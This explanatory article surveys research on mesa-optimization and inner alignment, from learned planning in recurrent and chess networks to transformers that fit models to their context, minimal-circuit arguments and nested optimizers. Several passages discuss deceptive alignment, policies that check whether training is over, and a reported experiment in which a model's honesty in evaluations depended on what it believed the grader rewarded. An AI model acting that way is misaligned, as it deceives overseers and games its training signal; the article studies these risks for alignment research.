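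Scholl answered that it was difficult to imagine a network finding its way through mazes without something like search, and pointed to an experiment designed to detect planning. In this "two-step task", each of two first actions usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other one, and one of the second stages gives a reward much more often. If a reward follows an unusual transition, a player that only repeats rewarded actions will choose the same first action again, while a planner will switch because the other action is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage. The trained network switched, even though the algorithm that trained it did no planning.

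This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that other interpretations were possible. A player could work out which stage is currently rewarded and use a stored response for each case, and in the 2018 simulations such a strategy earned about as much reward as planning. Distinguishing it from planning requires looking inside the network, as Taufeeque and colleagues later did with the Sokoban player.

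Abram Demski suggested separating *mesa-search* from *mesa-control*. A mesa-searcher generates options and evaluates them. A mesa-controller uses learned responses to steer towards a goal and, like a thermostat, does not consider alternatives. Only the mesa-searcher meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. This distinction shows why the two sides could agree about the experiments and still disagree about mesa-optimization. A learned reinforcement learning algorithm is hard to classify because it may not search but, unlike a thermostat, can adapt to new situations and behave in unexpected ways. Demski thought that what matters for safety is how general the inner learning is, since training constrains a system less if it can learn new things while running. After Shah's reply, Demski reduced his assessment of the evidence from significant to small, but he still expected inner alignment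 problems to be more common than he had previously thought.

Demski had also wondered why training would build a second reinforcement learner when the first one already worked. One possibility was that the outer loop learned too slowly or got rewards too rarely. Another explanation, from Hubinger, is that the outer loop updates the weights only after the agent has acted, so if acting well in an episode requires learning during it, the network has to do that learning itself.

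This explanation is right for the 2016 systems, because their weights did not change in response to a new task until the network had already spent some time on it. It is weaker as a general explanation. Another participant pointed out that an outer algorithm can update the weights after every step, and that a recurrent state also changes only after the network receives the result of its action. On this view, the inner loop's advantage is that activations can jump straight to a new estimate, while gradient descent must reach it in small local steps. Either way, the argument explains why a network would learn within an episode, but not whether it would do so by searching or what its objective would be.

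Hubinger agreed with Shah that the experiments were not evidence about the internal structure of the networks. Hubinger and colleagues had already named the two 2016 papers as the research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two views are compatible because the set-up is the right one for producing a mesa-optimizer, even though the measurements cannot show whether it did.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

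Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this kind of learning without a recurrent state because they can reread the whole history of actions and rewards at each step. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Laskin and colleagues coined the term *in-context reinforcement learning* for this in their 2022 work on Algorithm Distillation. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition in which the network learns as it processes its input, without changing its parameters, and performs better as information about the task accumulates. Later research, including *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), studies tasks that change while the agent is working on them.

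The survey distinguishes reinforcement pretraining, as in RL², from supervised pretraining. This matters for alignment because the two have different base objectives. Algorithm Distillation, a supervised method, records the complete learning history of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, from early failures to later successes. A transformer then learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. On a new task, the transformer continues the pattern of improvement.

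The source algorithm was maximizing reward, but the transformer's base objective is to predict that algorithm's actions accurately. A transformer that found the rewards faster than the source algorithm would predict those actions less accurately and score worse in training. By the 2019 definitions, an inner learner that simply maximizes reward would be aligned with the base objective in RL² but misaligned with it here, even if reward is what the designers ultimately want.

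A second supervised method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of earlier actions and rewards, which may come from random play. In theory, under ideal conditions such as unlimited training data, it will behave like Thompson sampling, which picks each action with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that it is the best one. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained transformers do this in practice.

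The two-armed bandit illustrates both of their tests. First, the order of results should not matter, so a win and then a loss on A should leave the belief at 0.5, as should a loss and then a win. Second, a player should not expect its belief to rise or fall on average. At a belief of 0.75, another pull of A wins with probability 0.625, which raises the belief to 0.9, and loses with probability 0.375, which lowers it to 0.5. The expected belief after the pull is $0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, the same as before it.

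The transformers consistently failed both tests on three families of bandits, even when they earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling. (For the second test, Chen and colleagues had to use variants that also predict rewards.) Forcing the networks to ignore the order of results did not remove the failures. A statistical test can detect departures too small to matter in practice, so failing does not make the transformers bad learners. But it does show that good performance is not enough to identify the algorithm a network is running. Shah had made a similar point about search, and it also applies to the inner objective, since knowing which policy would be best for the training tasks does not tell researchers what the network has learned.

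The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Reward Is Enough* argues that they are in-context reinforcement learners, but notes that in earlier work on bandit problems, the models often needed artificial help and still did worse than purpose-built algorithms. That work dates from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Researchers at OpenAI ran an experiment on language models that resembles the test with separate signals. They fine-tuned versions of a model from different points in a reinforcement learning run on documents describing the grader, which determines the reward, and another authority as having different preferences, then measured whose preferences the model followed. The model favoured the grader more as the run progressed, while the differences between other pairs of authorities stayed small. Its honesty in alignment evaluations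 also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to the source of its reward in particular, not just to authority in general. Since the model learned about these preferences through fine-tuning, the experiment is better evidence about what the outer loop selects for than about what a model pursues when it learns from rewards in its context.

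## Transformers that fit a model to their own context

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, much as the frozen networks of 2016 learned a new bandit from a few pulls. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer's attention layers do this by using gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples while computing the output. They borrowed the term "mesa-optimization" from Hubinger and colleagues and gave it a second meaning in machine learning. In the workshop version of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, they define it as a learned process in which the network constructs an internal learning objective and then solves it through optimization. This definition does not require the network to have a goal in the world.

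### One gradient step inside an attention layer

A transformer represents its input as a series of tokens, each of which is a vector. From each token, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query. Its output for a token with query $q$ is a weighted sum of the other tokens' values, with more weight on those whose keys match $q$. Standard transformers pass the match scores through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. *Linear attention* leaves softmax out and uses the raw scores:

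$$\text{output} = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q).$$

Now suppose the context holds $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$. A linear model predicts $Wx$, and its least-squares loss on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

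$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The last expression is linear attention, with the $x_i$ as keys, the $y_i$ as values, $x$ as the query and $\eta/N$ as a constant factor. A layer with suitable weights therefore outputs the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step on the examples.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and the query 3, the gradient step gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction is 6. Linear attention gives the same prediction without computing $W$ explicitly. Its match scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and its output is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. If the pairs were (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same layer would behave as if $W$ were −1. The network's own weights are the same in both cases,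 and $W$ is only implicit in the activations.

The learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so training fixes it in advance. A rate of 0.4 is exactly right for inputs of 1 and 2. For the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, that rate gives $W = 8$ and a prediction of 24.

### What training finds

The derivation shows that an attention layer can do this, but not that training will produce such a layer. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear rules. Each task had ten examples, with ten numbers per input and one per output, and they never repeated a task. The base objective was the squared error on one final query. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best learning rate and made almost the same predictions.

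Two different algorithms could produce matching predictions, so the researchers also compared weights. They corrected the trained weights for scale and averaged them with the hand-written ones, and the averaged weights performed as well as either set. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step deteriorated in the same way, as the doubled pairs above would suggest. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for the curvature of the loss. The agreement was weaker with softmax attention.

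These networks trained on ready-made regression problems, whereas language models train on predicting the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, closed part of this gap. Each of their sequences followed a rule $s_{t+1} = W^* s_t$ plus noise, with a new random matrix $W^*$ every time. The base objective was the error in predicting the next observation, and the proposed mesa-objective at time $t$ was

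$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's implicit estimate of $W^*$. A network cannot do well here by memorizing one matrix, so it has to infer the rule from the sequence. This is the kind of variety that the 2019 paper expected to favour learned optimizers.

A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer) with a 16-parameter expression, with almost no loss in performance. Standard seven-layer transformers with softmax first learned to join each observation to the one before it, which in effect builds a training set of input–output pairs. The next observation then became easier to read off the activations with each further layer, and the prediction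 error closely followed that of seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. This is good evidence, but less direct than for the single layer, because it rests on performance and readouts rather than on matching weights.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training is guaranteed to produce this algorithm. They proved that a one-layer linear transformer whose weights start with a suitable structure learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence meets a certain statistical condition. The condition is met when the vector's coordinates are independent and share the same well-behaved distribution with an average of zero. If every sequence starts with the same vector of ones, the network will not in general learn plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it learns a version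 that also rescales the inputs.

Even when the algorithm emerges, it can work badly. When the first vectors are drawn from a normal distribution, the predictions average one fifth of the true value, however long the test context, because the learning rate is fixed. In these sequences each coordinate keeps its initial size, and a coordinate of size $|x|$ needs a rate of $1/x^2$. Large coordinates dominate the squared error, so training produces a rate that suits them, $1/(5\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size. This rate is a fifth of what a coordinate of typical size needs. When each first vector has a single non-zero entry of fixed size, one rate suits every sequence and the network predicts correctly.

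Fully minimizing the network's least-squares loss would give the right answer, but the network takes only one step, and that step is the wrong size. An observer who saw only the predictions might mistakenly conclude that the network had the wrong inner objective.

One remedy is to build a better optimizer into the network. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed a layer that uses an iterative solver to find the best-fitting $W$ at every token. They trained language models with this layer, of up to a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. The largest matched an ordinary transformer of the same size in average next-token prediction, but it did worse at recalling information from its context, scoring 41.8% against the transformer's 52.3%. The solver normally ran for 30 steps, but letting it stop once its error was small enough reduced the average to about nine without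 hurting performance.

MesaNet's objectives are partly written by its designers and partly found by training. The designers wrote the solver and chose squared error, while training determines the keys and values, and therefore what each attention head predicts and from what inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this to mesa-optimization, but note that training discovers the objectives and not the optimizers. Designers learn little from knowing that a head minimizes squared error unless they also know what its targets represent.

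### The dispute over pretrained language models

All of this evidence, apart from MesaNet, comes from small networks and synthetic data. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. Mainly using experiments on Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, they argue against the claim that this equivalence holds on any well-defined task for the weights that ordinary pretraining produces.

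Shen and colleagues' best argument is about the order of examples. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result regardless of their order, but LLaMA's predictions changed noticeably when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in its prompt. Its predictions also changed more than those of copies trained on the examples with two common optimizers that can be sensitive to order. Transformers trained on bandit problems also failed Chen and colleagues' order test, so the problem is not limited to language.

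Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same examples used in its prompts and compared the two methods on four text-classification datasets. The model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. When classifying news stories, the model reached 42% accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a familiar task from the examples and then rely on what it has already learned.

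These experiments count heavily against the idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the language model. They count less against von Oswald's proposal, in which gradient descent adjusts a small implicit model and leaves the language model's weights alone. Shen and colleagues did try updating only the value weights of a single layer, but acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model. They also object that the key and query matrices in the hand-written construction are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are far less sparse. This objection is weaker because only certain products of the matrices have to match, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out in 2022, and many dense matrices have the same product.

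The broad claim of equivalence therefore looks false for LLaMA-7B, but language models may still sometimes fit an implicit model as one method among several. According to the 2022 paper, its findings were likely to explain only part of a complex process. LLaMA-7B is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments provide little evidence about what the strongest current models do.

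### Levels that depend on the description

Even when linear attention carries out a gradient step, more than one loss can give that same step. In 2025, von Oswald and colleagues derived the same layer from a different loss, $-y^\top W x$, which is lower when the output $Wx$ points in the direction of $y$. In the worked example, a step of size 0.2 on this loss adds 0.4 to $W$ for the first pair and 1.6 for the second, so the total is 2 and the prediction is 6, as before.

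The two descriptions imply the same behaviour for the single layer but assign it different objectives. Squared error is lowest at $W = 2$. The other loss adds up to $-10W$ over the two pairs, so it keeps falling as $W$ grows and has no minimum. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) similarly objects that the general correspondence between linear attention and gradient descent leaves the loss function and the dataset unspecified.

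Adding layers can show which loss the model is descending. In the 2022 construction, each layer also subtracts the current prediction from the example targets, so in the worked example both targets become 0 and a second layer changes nothing. With the other loss and unchanged targets, a second layer would push $W$ to 4. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly, with a slightly reduced step size, its loss fell exactly as it does in gradient descent on squared error. The question of which loss that network was descending therefore had a definite answer, but a single pass through the layer could not reveal it.

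In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues apply this kind of description to nearly everything in machine learning. Their basic unit is the *associative memory*, an operator $\mathcal{M}$ that maps a set of keys $\mathcal{K}$ to a set of values $\mathcal{V}$. An objective $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ measures how good the mapping is, and learning means finding

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}}\ \tilde{\mathcal{L}}\big(\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{K});\,\mathcal{V}\big).$$

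The keys and values may be tokens or gradients. A memory's *context* is the data it learns from. The levels are ordered by *update frequency*, the number of times a memory changes per data point. In an ordinary transformer, the weights outside the attention blocks have an update frequency of zero once training ends, while Behrouz and colleagues assign attention an infinite update frequency.

Gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights by a running sum of gradients, is their simplest example of two levels. Write $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, $m_t$ for the sum and $W_t$ for the weights being trained:

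$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta g_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1}.$$

The first equation is also the solution of a small optimization problem:

$$m_{t+1} = \arg\min_{m}\ \Big(-\langle m, g_t\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert m - m_t\rVert^2\Big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-g_t + (m - m_t)/\eta = 0$, which rearranges to the original update. The momentum term has thereby acquired an objective, $-\langle m, g_t\rangle$, which is low when $m$ is large and points the same way as the gradient. An inner process takes gradient steps on that objective, and an outer process uses the result to change the weights. (In practice momentum gradually forgets old gradients, which corresponds to adding a penalty on the size of $m$.)

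Linear attention adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to its memory of the context, $\mathcal{M}$, at each token, which is a gradient step on $-\langle \mathcal{M}k_t, v_t\rangle$. Training adjusts the weights that produce the keys, values and queries. Training with momentum adds a third process, so the number of optimizers in the system depends on which of these processes one counts as optimizers.

| What counts as an optimizer | Optimizers found | Number |
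|---|---|---|
| A process that trains the network's weights | Training | 1 |
| Also a process that fits a model to the context | Training, context memory | 2 |
| Also any running sum that one can write as gradient steps | Training, context memory, momentum | 3 |

The count rises further if each attention head has a separate memory. It is also unclear where the third row stops, because anything that accumulates can be rewritten as gradient descent. If $r$ millimetres of rain fall into a gauge, the water level $h$ rises by $r$, which is one gradient step on the objective $-hr$, but calling the gauge an optimizer adds nothing to our understanding of it.

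The formalism is still useful for designing better learning systems, which is what Behrouz and colleagues want to do. Treating momentum as a memory led them to new optimizers and to Hope, a model intended to keep learning. They also note that their levels describe a procedure, whereas in classical multilevel optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy. But one cannot find the number of inner alignment problems in a system by counting its levels in this sense.

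A level of optimization is relevant to alignment only if the process above it selected its objective and could have selected a different one that scored at least as well. This excludes momentum, because programmers wrote its update rule. It includes the context memory of a trained attention layer, because training determined which inputs the layer fits to which targets.

It is less clear whether that memory is an optimizer in the 2019 paper's sense. A single linear layer multiplies and adds without comparing options, and the objective appears only in the derivation. MesaNet's solver and a deep stack of layers come closer because they improve a candidate solution over several steps. The definition doesn't specify how many steps count as a search, and probably nothing important depends on the answer. It is more useful to ask whether describing a component as an optimizer helps predict anything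 that a plainer description would miss. Saying that momentum adds up gradients already describes it completely, whereas the least-squares description of the 2023 transformers correctly predicted a mistake.

### Fitting the context and pursuing an outcome

That mistake appeared when von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained transformers a different kind of task, with prompts made up of separate question–answer pairs. The networks improved with more examples, but less than they should have. They had learned to predict every item from the one before it, so they also used the previous answer to predict each new question.

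In the earlier example, the prompt would read 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. The correct pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), but a network that pairs all neighbours also fits (2, 2) and (4, 3). The best fit to all four pairs is $W = 26/25 = 1.04$, which gives a prediction of about 3.1 for the input 3, instead of 6. An ordinary least-squares program that paired the items the same way showed a similar pattern of errors. Adding a specially tuned separator token between the pairs improved the transformers considerably.

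This has the form of pseudo-alignment. On the training sequences, fitting each item from the previous one agrees with the base objective of predicting well. On the new prompts, the network still fits competently, but to the wrong target. If the implicit fitting counts as optimization, this is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and one of the few that researchers have traced to a known mechanism.

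It is also harmless, and a larger network with the same kind of objective would not obviously be dangerous. The loss $L_t$ covers only tokens already in the context, which the network's outputs cannot change. It ranks models of the data by how well they fit, not future states of the world, so it creates no incentive to make later tokens easier to predict, to acquire resources or to resist modification. An objective about outcomes does rank future states, so a system that pursues one chooses its outputs for their effects.

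The 2019 definitions cover both kinds, because they place no restriction on what a mesa-objective is about. The safety concern behind inner alignment is almost entirely about objectives that concern outcomes, such as an agent's objective of reaching red objects. Deceptive alignment requires an objective of this kind, since a system has no motive to protect its objective from training unless it favours some futures over others. Evidence that transformers carry out gradient descent in context is therefore not evidence that they have such objectives, even though papers on both subjects use the word "mesa-optimizer".

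It is still plausible that the first kind could become part of the second. A system that plans in an unfamiliar environment needs a model of that environment, and fitting the context is one way to get it. Suppose a network has to choose $x$ so that $y$ comes out at 10. Once it has fitted $W = 2$, it can calculate that $x$ should be 5. The fitting supplies the 2, but the target of 10 has to come from somewhere else. If the network had wrongly fitted $W = 1.04$, it would choose an $x$ of about 9.6 and get a $y$ of about 19. This would be a failure like the cleaning robot's, with nothing wrong with the target.

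An attention head might also fit something closer to a goal than a law of motion is. Training determines which targets the head fits, and if the network acts for rewards, those targets could be the rewards that followed earlier actions. The implicit model would then estimate how much reward an action will bring, and a network that picked the action with the highest estimate would be doing in-context reinforcement learning. The fitting loss would still depend only on past data, but the network's choices would depend on predicted outcomes.

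The experiments support one half of this case by showing that gradient descent can build a working learning algorithm when tasks vary enough, even if nobody specifies one. They provide no evidence for the other half, a learned preference among outcomes, because these networks were all trained on prediction and none had to act. The Sokoban network did act, and Taufeeque and colleagues found a learned measure of value in it, but the rules of Sokoban never change, so the network didn't need to fit them in context. Both components would be useful to a network trained to act in many environments with unfamiliar rules, and examining the internals of such a network would be the most direct way to find out whether training combines them.

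## Optimizers built by a learned optimizer inside a network

A *mesa-mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that a mesa-optimizer produces, two levels below the base optimizer. By the test Hubinger applied to planning a game of Go, a network contains a mesa-mesa-optimizer only if its learned optimizer searches over ways of optimizing while the network runs, and picks one. A network that fits a model to its context and then plans with that model would contain two optimizing processes. If gradient descent had written both routines into the weights, neither would have produced the other, so they would not be nested.

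The maze example in *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* passes this test because the post stipulates that the trained network aims for (10, 10) but picks, at runtime, a route-finder that maximizes distance from the origin. Another example is less clear. In it, a language model learns to classify scientific papers, and part of it specializes in summarizing them. The summarizer creates another part to describe equations and trains it to produce descriptions that the summarizer rates highly, which may be false but easy to believe. In ordinary training, however, gradient descent adjusts every part of a network by its effect on the final score, so the summarizer cannot train anything. The post suggests that this example requires a model with some control over its own training, for instance because its outputs are reused as training data.

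### The middling-competence argument

The post argues that a learned optimizer is unlikely to create a misaligned successor if it is either weak or highly capable. A weak one cannot build an optimizer at all, while a highly capable one has a strong incentive not to build something powerful with different goals and knows how to align anything it does build. The danger comes from an optimizer of intermediate capability, which can build a successor but cannot align it, or does not realize that building it is a mistake. A network might enter this range partway through training, as its competence grows.

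The argument holds only if an optimizer's ability to align successors eventually catches up with its ability to build them. But a more competent optimizer can also build more powerful successors, which may be harder to align. If the ability to build them stays ahead, the dangerous range has no upper limit.

The incentive also works only on an optimizer that considers the consequences of what it builds. Gradient descent doesn't, and neither do the transformers that fit a small model to their context. An inner process of this kind could be very good at finding models that score well, yet nothing would steer it away from a model with its own objective. Training offers some protection, because gradient descent selects against building successors that lower the network's score, but it doesn't select against building successors that do well in training and fail later.

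The author concluded that developers should avoid learned optimizers rather than try to align them. Commenters replied that this was unrealistic. One argued that models that optimize will be much more powerful and useful than models that don't, so competition will favour them. Another argued that general intelligence requires planning, and that a learned planner is already a mesa-optimizer. In a 2023 note, the author largely conceded the point, writing that the advice "just sounds like never building powerful AI". The author added that the post came close to an important problem, robust delegation (handing a task to another agent so that it still serves one's own goals), but didn't contribute much to it.

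### A correct objective with an unsafe search

Hubinger had described a related problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which pointed out that a learned optimizer's search may be unsafe even if its objective matches the loss function. Discussions of inner alignment usually assume that a matching objective is enough to make the optimizer safe. Suppose a model has learned to run its own training procedure, which looks for policies with low expected error. Its objective is exactly what the designers wanted, but even if they have a guarantee that the model is not deceiving them, that guarantee does not cover the policy that its procedure finds.

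The designers faced the same problem one level up, where a correct loss function did not ensure a correct model. This is the problem of "forwarding" a safety guarantee to the inner learning process. A deceptive model could also exploit the lack of a guarantee by choosing a search that tends to find policies aligned with itself rather than with the loss function.

The theoretical case for this worry comes from a question the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed in *Open question* (2018). A search for an algorithm with a good record of predictions may find a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only so that the search will select it. A search for the simplest adequate program seems especially vulnerable, because a short program can combine a powerful search with a simple objective, and most simple objectives are not the intended one.

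Penalizing computation looked more promising, because a deceptive program has to spend computation working out whether it is still in training, which an honest program does not need to do. Christiano therefore asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could be deceptive. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates, so its size measures all the computation it can do.

### The minimal-circuits counterexample

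Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a minimal circuit could be deceptive, given two assumptions. In the argument below, $V_T(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ on task $T$.

1. Take a set $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks and a required average score $B$. Let $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ be the smallest circuit that reaches this average.
2. Assume that the tasks are so varied that $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ works by searching for a policy for the task in front of it and then running that policy. The tasks might be to classify an image on the basis of some training data supplied with it.
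3. Assume that for one task, $T_{\text{bad}}$, this search finds a deceptive policy.
4. Merge the whole set into one large task, $T^*$. Each episode of $T^*$ draws one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and stays inside it until the end.
5. The score on the merged task is then the average over the original ones:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

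6. A circuit therefore scores at least $B$ on $T^*$ exactly when it averages at least $B$ on the set. The smallest such circuit is $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ in both cases, and it behaves deceptively whenever an episode draws $T_{\text{bad}}$.

A penalty on circuit size can still allow a deceptive policy with wasteful extra steps, because the smallest search does not find the smallest policies. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with an honest policy that takes 50 gates. Storing all of these policies takes 50,000 gates. A thorough search that always finds the 50-gate policy takes 9,000 gates, and a cruder one that finds policies of 120 gates takes 4,000. With the space to run one policy included and other overheads ignored, the totals are 9,050 and 4,120 gates. The smallest circuit therefore uses the cruder search, and the policies it finds have 70 more gates than an honest policy needs, perhaps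 enough for a check on whether training is over.

A commenter noticed that steps 4 to 6 use no facts about deception or search and would work for any property that a circuit might have on some inputs. The merging shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than its topic, but replied that the story about search makes the two assumptions believable. The proof's link to deception therefore depends entirely on those assumptions.

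Another commenter doubted the first of them. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they cannot write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best solution, whether or not anyone could have written it, and so has no need to search if it can contain the answers. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every added task, while a learning algorithm does not. For a large enough collection of convex functions (bowl-shaped functions with no false minima), he found it hard to see how a circuit could find the minimum more efficiently than with something like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table would be too large, but still expected good heuristics to beat search.

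The choice of circuits matters because a circuit has to evaluate its whole table on every input, whereas an ordinary program can jump to the one entry it needs. This makes the counterexample more convincing for the smallest circuit than for the fastest program, but developers train neither. They fix the size of a network in advance and look for the best performance at that size. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that when computation and memory are fixed, search takes up resources that the network could have used for a better policy. This is a good reason to doubt that searches over policies are common inside networks, though it does not rule them out where the tasks are varied enough.

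A property that designers impose on the outer search does not automatically apply to an inner one. Hubinger suggests looking for a training process that produces models which use that same process themselves. One candidate is to forbid any gate in a circuit from sending its output to more than one place. The parts of such a circuit cannot share work, so it seems that the whole can be smallest only if every part is. However, the circuit would have to repeat a calculation each time it needed the result, which would make it hugely inefficient and probably poor at generalizing.

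### Computation, memory and a reason to bother

To build another optimizer, a mesa-optimizer needs enough sequential computation and somewhere to store the result. The new optimizer also has to be useful enough to justify the resources it takes.

Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* that one transformer can, in principle, fine-tune another within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). They designed TINT, a transformer with fewer than 2 billion parameters that fine-tunes an inner transformer of 125 million parameters in this way. They estimated that earlier designs would have needed trillions of parameters to do this for a much simpler inner model.

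TINT cannot change its own weights while it runs, so it holds the inner model's weights in its activations, as extra tokens placed before the text. It runs the inner model on the first part of the text, computes an approximate gradient, updates the inner model's weights, and uses the updated model to predict the rest. To save space, it leaves out part of the gradient through attention and updates only the weights that produce the values. Training on the first 30% of each passage lowered the inner model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.6 to 29.3, compared with 29.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. On seven classification tasks without worked examples, average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 72.0%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

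TINT shows what a transformer can express. Panigrahi and colleagues wrote the procedure by hand and altered the standard attention pattern to make it work, and they acknowledge that it offers limited insight into existing models. The inner model also came from ordinary pretraining, and TINT only adjusted it.

Each training step makes the outer network deeper. This severely limits the number of steps, so the experiments used at most three. The inner model, OPT-125M, has 12 layers. Each training step requires a forward and a backward pass through them, and the final prediction requires another forward pass. If every simulated layer takes at least one real layer, $N$ steps need at least $12(2N + 1)$ layers. That is 84 layers for three steps and more than 24,000 for a thousand, while large language models have on the order of a hundred. A forward pass could train a much shallower inner model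 for more steps, but such a model is less likely to be an optimizer itself.

A language model that writes out its reasoning runs one forward pass per token, so its total computation is not limited to what fits in a single pass. It is limited instead by memory. Later passes can reread earlier activations, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed, so an ordinary transformer can return information from its top layer to its bottom layer only through the text it writes. An inner optimizer that took thousands of steps to build would have to pass through that text, which would make it closer to a written program than to a hidden part of the network. Recurrent networks avoid this restriction because they carry their internal state from step to step.

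The benefit is also smaller than it is one level up. The toy model in the 2019 paper can be applied again to the mesa-optimizer. Suppose it has $x$ units of effort to spend in one context, which contains $n$ subproblems. It can divide the effort among them directly, or first spend $g(y)$ to build an optimizer that then applies $y$ to each. The second plan gives each subproblem

$$\frac{x - g(y)}{n} + y,$$

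which is more than $x/n$ only if $n > g(y)/y$. If building the optimizer costs 50 times the effort it later supplies to each subproblem, the context has to contain more than 50 of them. Gradient descent spreads the cost of building a routine over the whole of training, so it can usually provide a useful routine more cheaply than the network can build one at runtime. The exception is a long task of a kind that training could not anticipate.

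### Learned planning in chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have found the first level of learned optimization, or something close to it, in networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural-network chess engine. It normally combines a network with a hand-written search through possible moves, but the part of the network that proposes moves plays well without the search. The version studied in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters.

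*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, tested whether a chess-playing network considers future moves in puzzles with one clearly best line. The researchers replaced the network's activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, and a simple probe could predict the third move from the activations.

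Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found that the network often finds the correct move but plays a different one. They read off the move the network would have made after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was operating normally in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

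Put simply, training produced both look-ahead and a habit of caution that sometimes overrides it. One could also describe this as a planner overruled by a second agent that prefers safety, but neither the look-ahead nor the habit selected the other, so there is no third level of optimization. The finding is also evidence against treating the network as a single optimizer that always picks the best action by its mesa-objective.

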